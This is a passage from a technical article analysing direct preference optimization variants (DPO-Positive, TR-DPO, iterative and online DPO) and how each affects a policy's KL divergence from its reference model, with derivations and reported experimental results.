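| DPO + SFT | 347 | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 240 | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 177 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

DPO-Positive reduced the KL by 35% relative to DPO, while the SFT term reduced it by 7%. This is direct evidence that a one-sided penalty can limit divergence in a real language model, even though its loss allows solutions far from the reference. The penalty probably did better than the SFT term because it switches off once the chosen response's likelihood has recovered. At a weight of 1, the SFT term's pull on the chosen response was at least ten times DPO's, so a smaller weight might have worked better.

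The KL reductions start from a very high value. If the figures are in nats per response, 240 is about five times the ideal policy's maximum of 46 nats at this $\beta$ for a reward range of 4.6, although *Rethinking DPO* describes DPO-Positive and BDPO as staying closely aligned with the reference. The learning rate was also 50 to 100 times higher than in the runs that produced the benchmark scores, and the model was trained on every pair 100 times. The KL values come from one run per configuration, and the paper does not explain how it estimated them, so their ordering is more informative than the exact values.

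A smaller experiment in the same paper shows where the remaining divergence might come from. A small network chose among four responses to each of four prompts, and two responses per prompt were absent from the data. DPO-Positive kept the probabilities of the chosen responses from falling but hardly raised some of them, while those of the rejected responses went to zero. As with DPO, some of the absent responses gained probability.

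None of the four language-model runs used a larger $\beta$. Plain DPO with a larger $\beta$ might also reach a KL of 240, and without its benchmark scores at that KL, we cannot tell whether DPO-Positive offers a better trade-off or only a stronger constraint.

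## Updating the reference model during training

The SFT term and DPO-Positive change the loss and keep the reference model fixed. Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) keeps the DPO loss but replaces the reference with more recent versions of the policy during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for overoptimization in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024). In their experiments, the best TR-DPO policies were further from the starting model than the best DPO policies, although *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits such updates with "preventing excessive divergence".

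### Soft and hard updates

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference's. A soft update blends the two after every training step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

A hard update copies the policy into the reference, $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \theta$, once every $\tau$ steps. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary DPO. The same updates turn IPO into TR-IPO and KTO into TR-KTO. KTO is a related method that scores chosen and rejected responses separately against a baseline. For DPO, the updates add 3–4% to training time.

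With soft updates, the reference stays very close to the policy. If every training step moves the parameters by the same amount, the reference settles $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps behind, which is 0.67 steps at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 0.25 steps at $\alpha = 0.8$. The starting model's weight in the reference also shrinks quickly. At $\alpha = 0.6$, it is $0.4^{10}$ after ten steps, or about one in ten thousand. With hard updates at $\tau = 512$, the reference can be up to 511 steps old.

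With a soft reference, the log-ratios in the loss therefore measure how much the policy changed over roughly the last step of training. The margin $\Delta$ stays near zero on every pair, which keeps DPO's gradient weight near its initial value of $\beta/2$. The loss barely depends on how far the policy has moved since the start, so $\beta$ mostly scales the size of the updates. This is an approximation, since the KL that Gorbatovski and colleagues measured still varied with $\beta$.

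### Why a new reference might help

Gorbatovski and colleagues base their argument on the curvature of the loss. With respect to the margin, the second derivative of the DPO loss on a pair is

$$\beta^2\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

The DPO loss depends on $\Delta$, the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for the chosen response minus the same log-ratio for the rejected one. The loss's curvature is largest at $\Delta = 0$. When $\beta\Delta$ reaches 5, the curvature is 38 times smaller than at zero and the gradient is 75 times smaller. One hypothesis is that this flatness makes it hard for training to leave a phase in which chosen and rejected responses both lose probability. Copying the policy into the reference sets $\Delta$ back to zero and restores the curvature.

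The argument explains why learning resumes after an update, but not why the chosen responses should regain probability. The restored gradient still comes from the DPO loss, so it widens the margin between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities without determining either one. In the three-response example, where the only preference is for a over b, every policy that never produces b still minimizes the loss after an update. If c has risen from 0.10 to 0.50 by then, the new reference gives c a probability of 0.50, and log-ratios measured against it no longer include that rise.

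Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the small recurrent network that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues had used to study DPO. The network chooses a path through a tree with nine possible paths. They fine-tuned it on three paths for 50 epochs, then trained it for 200 epochs on a single preference between two of the three. Averaged over 100 random seeds, plain DPO left some probability on paths outside the pair. TR-DPO left less there and raised the probability of the chosen path, either with $\alpha = 0.6$ or with $\tau = 8$. TR-IPO improved on IPO in the same way. Plain KTO didn't have the problem.

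So the updates can change where training ends up, even though they leave the worst solutions available. However, the experiment does not measure divergence. One of the seven paths outside the pair was in the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning gave each of the three paths in that data a probability of about a third, a policy that always took the one outside the pair would be 1.1 nats from the starting model, the same distance as a policy that always took the chosen path.

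### How drift accumulates

If training solved each stage exactly, every new policy would be its reference reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $\pi_k$ the policy after stage $k$, which becomes the reference for the next stage. Then

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_K \propto \pi_0\, e^{Kr/\beta}.$$

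Training for $K$ stages gives the same result as a single stage with $\beta$ divided by $K$. The limit on the log-ratio to the starting model therefore rises from $R/\beta$ to $KR/\beta$, where $R$ is the reward range. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $R = 4.6$, three stages raise the limit from 46 to 138 nats.

Take two responses that are equally likely at the start, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$. Direct calculation gives:

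| Stage | Probability of the better response | KL to that stage's reference (nats) | KL to the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.031 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.012 | 0.603 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.005 | 0.653 |

The KL to the current reference shrinks at every stage while the KL to the starting model grows. A developer who monitored only the first would conclude that the policy had almost stopped moving. Even added together, the per-stage values come to only 0.23 nats, about a third of the KL to the starting model. That KL approaches $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, only because the better response started with a probability of one half.

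In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) derive the general form, in which each stage has its own reward $r_t$ and the final policy is the starting model $\pi_0$ reweighted by $e^{\sum_t r_t/\beta}$. They trained vision-language models on easy, medium and hard preference pairs in turn and replaced the reference between stages. Under this formula, the distance from $\pi_0$ keeps growing as long as the stages reward similar responses. They claim that replacing the reference prevents KL from accumulating across stages because the KL is zero at the start of each one, but that KL is measured against the new reference, which at that point is a copy of the policy.

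The extra freedom is useful because some chosen responses in the later stages are nearly impossible under the original model, so a policy that produces them must have a very large KL divergence from it. With a fixed reference, the RLHF objective would penalize such responses heavily. A reference that has already moved toward them reduces the penalty, which helps the model learn the hard pairs but also weakens the constraint.

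The formula also covers replacing the reference only once. *Pre-DPO* (2025) trains a model and then uses it as the reference for a second round on the same data. If both rounds reached their exact solutions, this would have the same effect as halving $\beta$, whichever model the second round started from.

For IPO, updating the reference removes a useful stopping point. In the version that Gorbatovski and colleagues use, the squared loss is lowest when the margin between the two log-ratios is $1/(2\beta)$. Each hard update applies the same target again relative to the new reference, so the total margin can reach $K/(2\beta)$ after $K$ stages. At $\beta = 0.01$, their setting for TR-IPO, it can reach 50 nats after one stage and 150 after three.

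### The trust region in the name

The name comes from trust-region policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method by Schulman and colleagues. As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe it, each update picks the policy with the highest estimated improvement among those that satisfy

$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The bar denotes an average over the situations the previous policy $\pi_k$ encounters. Achiam and colleagues prove that such an update can lower performance by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$.

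TR-DPO has no $\delta$. Between two hard updates it is ordinary DPO, so it can move probability to responses outside the data just as freely. More frequent updates shorten each stage, but they also do less to keep the model close to its older versions.

Even a strict trust region would limit only the individual steps. When small steps all push the policy in the same direction, the KL to the starting model grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Ten steps of 0.001 nats each then put the policy about 0.1 nats from the starting model, although the steps sum to only 0.01 nats.

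### Quality and KL in the experiments

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of dialogues in which raters chose the more helpful or less harmful reply. They used several values of $\beta$, with $\alpha = 0.6$ or $\tau = 512$, and measured how far the trained models diverged from the original SFT model. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers from 1 to 10 on qualities such as coherence, correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness.

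At low KL, DPO and TR-DPO had similar ratings. As KL increased, DPO's ratings began to fall, while TR-DPO's kept rising to a higher peak at a larger KL. IPO and KTO showed the same pattern. TR-DPO therefore offers a better trade-off between quality and KL, but its advantage appears mainly in policies that have moved far from the starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that the updates "relax the initial constraints on divergence from the SFT policy" but argue that moving away is harmless if quality improves.

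At the same $\beta$, TR-DPO moves the model further than DPO does. To compare the two at equal KL, Gorbatovski and colleagues had to set $\beta$ to 0.03 for TR-DPO and 0.01 for DPO. The accumulation formula roughly predicts this for hard updates. Training on 160,800 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 1,256 steps. Updating the reference every 512 steps splits training into three stages, so a $\beta$ of 0.03 acts like 0.01. The agreement may be partly luck, because the last stage is short and soft updates needed the same $\beta$ even though they change the reference at every step.

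If each stage reached its exact solution, the two policies in this comparison would be identical and have the same ratings. TR-DPO's advantage at equal KL must therefore come from the path training takes, which the formula does not describe. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the advantage to less probability leaking to text outside the data. As evidence, they report that both chosen and rejected responses had higher log-probabilities under TR-DPO than under DPO at the same KL.

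It is unclear whether that KL is forward or reverse. The TR-DPO paper uses the forward KL to motivate the method, but describes the measurement only as the KL between the SFT model and the trained policies on the full test set, without giving the direction or the source of the responses. The SFT model had been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, so at equal forward KL, DPO and TR-DPO should give those responses about the same average log-probability. The averages differed, which is easier to explain if the measured quantity was the reverse KL, although the SFT model may also have fitted the chosen responses poorly.

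Pythia's outputs were sampled from only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.7. If the KL was the reverse KL, sampling this way would bias the estimate. The comparison also uses different sets of prompts for the ratings and the KL. The ratings came from 150 deliberately provocative prompts, while the KL came from the whole test set.

Length also complicates the comparison. TR-DPO models usually wrote shorter answers than DPO models at a similar KL, so if the KL was per response, their divergence per token was higher. The answers were not shorter with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.01$, where the model began to repeat words. The repetition may be a sign that the model has too little constraint when $\beta$ is very small and the reference follows the model closely.

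### Win rates on dialogue and summaries

The other experiments measured quality but not KL. GPT-4 compared answers from Pythia models of three sizes trained with TR-DPO and DPO, using 500 prompts each from Anthropic-HH and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. Both methods used $\beta = 0.05$. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that TR-DPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Model | HH, $\alpha = 0.6$ | HH, $\tau = 512$ | TL;DR, $\alpha = 0.6$ | TL;DR, $\tau = 512$ |
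|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 42.4–32.4 | 39.8–36.8 | 46.4–41.8 | 47.4–42.0 |
| 6.9B | 35.0–40.6 | 39.6–37.4 | 40.0–47.8 | 49.4–41.0 |
| 12B | 40.0–36.0 | 39.4–34.2 | 43.8–45.0 | 42.0–45.6 |

TR-DPO was ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons. The sampling error on each difference is about 4 points, so most of the results are inconclusive. TR-IPO and TR-KTO did better with hard updates on TL;DR, where they led by 14 and 15 points at 6.9 billion parameters.

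Updating the reference model too often made results worse. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic-HH, TR-DPO at $\tau = 64$ won 29.6% of comparisons and lost 51.0%. TR-KTO at the same setting won 2.6% and lost 88.0%.

### Results for Llama 3

The largest gains came from Llama-3-Base with 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback with $\alpha = 0.8$ or $\tau = 32$. The Arena-Hard benchmark uses GPT-4 to judge responses to difficult user requests. All values are win rates in percent.

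| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 23.9 | 21.3 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 25.7 | 20.2 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| TR-IPO, soft | 29.5 | 25.4 | 19.4 |
| TR-IPO, hard | 28.1 | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| TR-KTO, soft | 14.7 | 12.5 | 14.9 |
| TR-KTO, hard | 16.5 | 13.8 | 14.3 |

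The comparison probably overstates the gain for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores of the three original methods from an earlier paper whose set-up they had replicated. Yuan and colleagues, who also trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, reached 24.3 with plain DPO, although their SFT checkpoint may have differed. The values of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ were also the ones that scored best for TR-DPO in a sweep on AlpacaEval itself. For Llama-3-Instruct, the length-controlled score rose only from 40.3 to 43.5 with soft updates and to 42.8 with hard ones.

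In the sweep, TR-DPO's scores generally improved as the reference followed the policy more closely. They rose from 17.2 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 27.3 at $\alpha = 0.8$, and from 20.3 at $\tau = 256$ to 27.7 at $\tau = 32$. Training became unstable at $\alpha = 0.9$ or with $\tau$ below 16. The best settings were therefore close to the unstable ones, as Liu, Liu and Cohan found for small values of $\beta$.

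The reference's lag behind the trained model cannot fully explain the scores. A soft update with $\alpha = 0.1$ keeps the reference about nine steps behind and scored 17.2, while a hard update with $\tau = 16$ keeps it about eight steps behind on average and scored 26.4.

On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tasks, DPO averaged 71.2 for Llama-3-Base, and the two TR-DPO variants averaged 71.1 and 71.3. Harmful drift might have lowered the TR-DPO scores, but they stayed close to DPO's. Without KL values for Llama 3, we cannot tell how far the TR-DPO models had drifted.

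*ADPO* (2025) found that a reference that copied the policy every five epochs beat a fixed one in three of four scenarios, using small networks that learned from noisy preferences as they explored. But the paper recommends a fixed reference for learning from a teacher model's stored outputs, because that keeps the target stable.

### Convergence toward the preferred response

Repeated updates also have theoretical support. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, study iterative DPO, in which the policy from each round becomes the next round's reference. They state that every round brings the policy closer to an optimum $\pi^\star$ by at least the size of the step:

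$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{k+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_k) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k).$$

The proof substitutes the exact solution for $\pi_{k+1}$ into the left-hand side, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{k+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_k) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k) - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{k+1}}[r]\Big).$$

The inequality follows if $\pi^\star$ has at least as high an expected reward as $\pi_{k+1}$. Li, Zhang and colleagues say this condition holds because $\pi^\star$ maximizes expected reward, but they define $\pi^\star$ as proportional to $e^{r}$, and that policy still sometimes produces lower-reward responses.

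In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform start, the first stage produces exactly the policy $\pi^\star \propto e^r$, which gives the better response 73.1% of the time. The second stage overshoots $\pi^\star$, raising that rate to 88.1% and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_k)$ from zero to 0.08 nats. After five stages, the KL divergence is 0.77 nats.

The result does hold if $\pi^\star$ is the policy that always gives the response with the highest reward. In the example, the KL from this policy falls from 0.31 nats after one stage to 0.007 after five, while the KL to the starting model rises from 0.11 to 0.65.

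For a language model, the limit can be very far from the starting policy. If a single response has the highest reward, the policy converges to always producing it, and the reverse KL can reach hundreds of nats, as it can when an SFT loss makes a policy memorize one response. A larger $\beta$ only increases the number of rounds this takes. Reaching this limit is good if the reward is correct for every response, but it usually isn't, which is why there is a KL penalty.

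The proof also assumes that the reward stays the same and that every round reaches its exact solution. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that errors from noisy preferences pass into the next reference and can grow over the rounds. To counter this, it merges models across iterations. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the policy may never settle if preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

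### Checking each new reference

A more cautious schedule tests a new reference before adopting it. In *ATLAS*, Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use this approach to train a small Llama model to write programs for tasks such as route planning. They run the programs to score them, and the scores determine which program in a pair is the chosen one. At the end of each training phase, their method, EvoDPO, picks the recent checkpoint with the best score after subtracting a KL penalty. This checkpoint becomes the new reference only if its score exceeds the current reference's by a set tolerance and its estimated KL to that reference is below a budget $\delta_H$.

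This is closer to a true trust region than TR-DPO, but the budget applies to each promotion separately, so the reference can still move steadily away from the starting model over a series of promotions. When a checkpoint fails the check, the algorithm keeps the old reference but has no step that moves the policy back.

EvoDPO's KL estimate may also miss the change if the new policy has started to write quite different kinds of programs. It compares the two models' next-token distributions only along the preferred program for each prompt and averages over its tokens.

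### Keeping a fixed anchor

The simplest way to limit the total distance is to restart from the initial model in every cycle. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) compares this with continuing from the latest model. Both set-ups used DPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 40 to 160 pairs per cycle, with the model at the start of each cycle as the reference. Personality traits grew stronger over the cycles when training continued from the latest model, but not when it restarted from the initial model. This result fits the fact that restarting keeps the ideal limit at $R/\beta$ for any number of cycles. But restarting changes the policy's initial parameters as well as the reference, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects, and the strength of a trait is not a measure of KL.

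A method can also use two anchors at once. Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), which Li, Zhang and colleagues include in their framework, pulls each new policy toward both the previous policy and a fixed reference. Let $w$ be the fixed reference's share of the pull, and let that reference be the starting model. With the same reward in every round, the exact update is

$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_0^{\,w}\,\pi_k^{\,1-w}\,e^{r/\beta}.$$

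Repeating it from $\pi_0$ gives

$$\pi_K \propto \pi_0 \exp\left(\frac{1-(1-w)^K}{w}\cdot\frac{r}{\beta}\right).$$

As $w$ approaches zero, the factor in front of $r/\beta$ approaches $K$, the same factor as for a reference that always moves. For any positive $w$, the factor never exceeds $1/w$, so the log-ratio to the starting model stays below $R/(w\beta)$ however many rounds there are. This bound also holds if the reward changes between rounds, as long as its range never exceeds $R$.

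In the two-response example with $w = 0.5$, the policy is 0.31 nats from the starting model after five rounds and never gets further than 0.33. Without the fixed anchor, it reaches 0.65 nats after five rounds. TR-DPO's soft updates blend the policy with the previous reference, so the starting model's share shrinks toward zero instead of staying at $w$.

The limit assumes exact solutions, as DPO's does. INPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, so whether probability shifts to text outside the pairs still depends on which responses the pairs contain.

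## Training on freshly sampled preference pairs

Most of the fixes so far train on a fixed set of pairs, which contains no information about new kinds of text that the policy starts to generate. Developers can instead sample new pairs of responses from the policy during training, have a reward model or another language model label the preferred response in each pair, and apply the DPO loss to these pairs. If the policy has shifted probability to unfamiliar text, that text then shows up in the training data, where the labeler can reject it.

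### Rounds and batches

Online DPO collects new pairs at every training step. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe the loop:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A language model acting as a judge picks the better one.
3. The policy takes one gradient step on the DPO loss for that pair.
4. The updated policy writes the next pair.

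Online AI feedback (OAIF) computes the gradient as if the sampled responses were fixed text, even though they depend on the policy's parameters. The update therefore has the same form as in ordinary DPO. OAIF also works with IPO and SLiC.

Iterative DPO collects its data in rounds. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes a version in which developers first fit a preference model to the original pairs. In each round, the policy generates $K$ responses to every prompt, and the preference model picks the best and the worst. Developers then train the policy on these pairs with ordinary DPO, and the next round uses a new share of the prompts.

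Within a round, the policy keeps changing while its data stay the same, but a small lag may be harmless. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) saved the pairs from an online run, shuffled them by varying amounts and trained a new policy on them. Light shuffling made no clear difference, while heavy shuffling lowered quality at a given KL.

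### Two separate choices

Fresh pairs do not require a fresh reference. The two choices give four combinations:

| | Fixed reference | Reference follows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | DPO | TR-DPO |
| Fresh pairs | OAIF | Iterative DPO with a reset reference |

Guo and colleagues keep the SFT model as the reference throughout. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, instead make each round's policy the reference for the next round and recommend improving the data and the reference together. Fresh pairs can expose drift from the starting model, but resetting the reference lets that drift accumulate over the rounds. An experiment that makes both changes at once cannot show which one produced the result.

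### How fresh pairs correct drift

In the three-response example, the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5) minimizes the DPO loss even though it gives half its probability to c, the worst response. If this policy samples its own pairs, half of them contain both a and c. Given the true rewards, raters would prefer c to a 27% of the time, but at $\beta = 1$ the policy's log-ratios imply 82%. The DPO gradient narrows this gap by lowering c's probability relative to a's.

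Kim and colleagues prove a general version. A gradient step raises a response's implicit reward if its true win rate against the other sampled responses exceeds the win rate the policy implies, and lowers it if the true win rate falls short. The change is larger for responses that appear more often in the data. The theorem's conclusion that a response absent from the data keeps its probability cannot hold in general for a language model, because probabilities sum to one and responses share parameters. But under online sampling, a response that gains enough probability will eventually appear in the data.

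If the labels follow Bradley–Terry, every response has nonzero probability under the policy, and each response has its own adjustable parameter, then the ideal policy $\pi^*$ is the only one at which all the expected updates are zero. This follows from considering the response whose true reward exceeds its implicit reward by the most. Its implicit reward margin over any other response is never too large, so its expected update is zero only if every such margin is correct. With a fixed reference and bounded rewards, convergence to $\pi^*$ would restore the $R/\beta$ limit that DPO loses on incomplete data.

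Sampling from the policy also brings back the KL penalty itself, at least approximately. Write $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response and $P(y \succ y')$ for the probability that the labeler prefers $y$ to $y'$. With both responses drawn from the policy, the expected step moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(P(y \succ y') - \sigma(\beta\rho(y) - \beta\rho(y'))\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y')\big)\Big].$$

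For small reward gaps and small margins, $\sigma(t)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + t/4$. Substituting this, and using the fact that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses, gives

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

This is a gradient step on the RLHF objective, including its reverse KL term. The derivation fails for stored pairs because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over them is generally not zero. The derivation also shows a drawback of resetting the reference. Right after a reset, every log-ratio is zero, so the KL term contributes nothing and the step follows only the reward.

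The approximation fails for large margins. In the earlier example, one response in a thousand is gibberish with a log-ratio of 1,000 nats. A run with 128 prompts per step samples 256 responses, so such a response appears about once every four steps, and any competent judge will reject it. But DPO's weight on the pair never exceeds $\beta$, twice its value at the first step, while the gradient of a true KL penalty grows with the log-ratio. Online DPO therefore corrects extreme drift more weakly than RLHF does.

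### Drift that every sample shares

Suppose the trained model opens every response with a phrase that the starting model would write once in 22,000 responses. The phrase adds 10 nats to each response's log-ratio, and so to the reverse KL, but these 10 nats cancel in the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios in a pair. The labeler cannot favor a response without the phrase either, since both responses contain it.

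Something must favor the phrase for the policy to reach that point. When half of the responses contain the phrase, half of the pairs compare a response that has it with one that does not, but when 99% of responses contain it, only 2% of pairs make that comparison. The correction therefore weakens as the policy's responses become more uniform, and a developer would have to measure KL to find the remaining 10 nats.

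Sampling settings can make this worse. Guo and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.9, so rare responses appear less often than they would under the policy's own distribution.

### Fixed chosen responses and fresh rejected ones

A cheaper variant keeps good chosen responses from people or a stronger model and takes only the rejected ones from the current policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* analyzes this variant and provides a formula that shows the effect of fresh data clearly. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the DPO loss is lowest at

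$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When the rejected responses come from the reference and never change, the log-ratio of each response is $1/\beta$ times $\log(\pi_w/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus a constant. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy goes ten times as far as the chosen distribution in the same direction. When they come from the policy itself, setting $\pi_l = \pi$ and solving gives

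$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_w(y \mid x)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}.$$

The factor of 10 becomes 0.91, so the policy stops just short of the chosen distribution.

Suppose two responses have equal probability under the reference, and the better one makes up 60% of the chosen responses. If the rejected responses are sampled from the reference, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ ends with a probability of 98% for the better response, at 0.61 nats from the reference. If they are freshly sampled from the current policy, it ends at 59% and 0.017 nats. The self-correction is strong here, but it keeps the policy near the distribution of chosen responses. If those come from a model that writes very differently from the reference, the policy can end almost as far from the reference as that model is.

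The paper reaches a similar conclusion by expanding the gradient for small $\beta$. In this set-up, the DPO loss behaves roughly like

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right),$$

which is an SFT loss plus a small reverse-KL penalty. The approximation drops a correction to the SFT term that is of the same order in $\beta$ as the penalty it keeps, so it supports the comparison with SFT better than it supports any exact strength for the penalty.

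The experiments compared this variant with continued SFT on the same chosen responses. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already been through SFT. On prompts from UltraFeedback, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.7 to 37.6 with the DPO variant and to 35.8 with SFT. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The scores are as close as the theory predicts, but the experiments measured only benchmark performance, and models with similar scores can be at different distances from the reference.

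### What human raters preferred

Guo and colleagues ran the best-known test of online DPO. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in a Google family, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. They trained on TL;DR summaries and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's dialogue data, at $\beta = 0.1$. Offline DPO used the stored human preferences for the same prompts. They picked the best checkpoint for each method, and human raters compared the two models' outputs.

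| Task | Online DPO won (%) | Tie (%) | Offline DPO won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 |

On TL;DR, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply around step 3,500, while online DPO's kept rising. At 128 pairs per step, offline DPO had trained on 448,000 pairs by that point. If it used the usual training set of about 92,000, it had gone through the data nearly five times. Guo and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that online feedback reduces overoptimization. But their curves plot quality against training steps rather than distance from the SFT model, so online DPO might have kept improving while moving further from that model. Its responses were also significantly longer, which tends to raise the KL per response. Raters still scored them higher than responses of similar length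 from the other methods.

The comparison changes both the data and the labeler, since humans labeled the offline pairs and PaLM 2-L labeled the online ones. Guo and colleagues repeated the TL;DR runs with smaller models as labelers. The table gives online DPO's win rates, as judged by the language model Gemini Pro.

| Judge during training | Against SFT (%) | Against offline DPO (%) | Against RLHF (%) |
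|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3 | 35.8 | 50.4 |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9 | 46.7 | 63.9 |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2 | 82.1 | 87.5 |

When the judge was the same size as the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO more often than it won. Fresh samples did not make up for the weaker labels, so much of online DPO's advantage in the human evaluation may come from the larger judge, PaLM 2-L. Online DPO with a fixed reward model, taken from an AI-feedback version of RLHF, won fewer than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with PaLM 2-L.

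### A labeler that favors the drift

Online sampling corrects drift only if the labeler prefers responses with less of it. Guo and colleagues tested this by changing the judge's instructions on the helpfulness task. When the judge was told to prefer helpful answers, the trained policy's answers averaged about 120 tokens. When it was told to prefer "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short" answers, the average fell to about 90 and 40. Human quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, compared with 3.19 for the SFT model. All three runs used the same loss and starting model, so the judge's instructions alone determined which way the length moved.

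The drift can also make a labeler less reliable. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate on an online policy's responses over training, as those responses became less like the preference model's training data. A response that the labeler overrates gets a favorable label each time the policy samples it, so fresh data then speed up the drift.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* simulates users who always prefer the newest model, so the preference labels favor drift. Each cycle takes its chosen responses from the latest model and its rejected ones from the initial model. Some runs that continued training from the latest model ended with an extreme form of a trait, such as superstitious optimism. In one example, average sentence length had dropped sharply by the fourth cycle, although an automatic coherence score fell only slightly.

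The formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* predicts even faster growth. At $\beta = 0.1$, each cycle would multiply the differences between log-ratios, measured against the initial model, by 11 when training continues and by 10 when it restarts from the initial model. Traits mostly didn't grow in the restarted runs, so those runs probably stopped well short of the minimizer. The exception fits this explanation because it used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, but its trait also stopped growing after the second cycle.

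### Labels that leave no doubt

The $R/\beta$ limit no longer holds if a labeler always prefers the same response of a pair, because the reward gap is then infinite. Automatic judges often come close to this because they judge a given pair the same way every time. With a judge that always ranks a over b over c, online DPO in the three-response example moves toward always answering a. A language model that converged on one long response like this could end hundreds of nats from its reference.

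Choosing the best and worst of $K$ responses makes the labels more one-sided still. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that a given response beats. If the labeler ranks responses consistently, the best of $K$ has density $Ku^{K-1}$ relative to the policy and the worst has density $K(1-u)^{K-1}$. Treating the two as independent draws, the formula for the DPO minimizer then gives an implied reward of

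$$\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l} = (K-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

For a response better than 90% of the others, the implied reward is 2.2 at $K = 2$ and 15.4 at $K = 8$. Using eight candidates instead of two therefore has about the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by seven. This is only a rough guide, because the best and worst responses in a set are not really independent.

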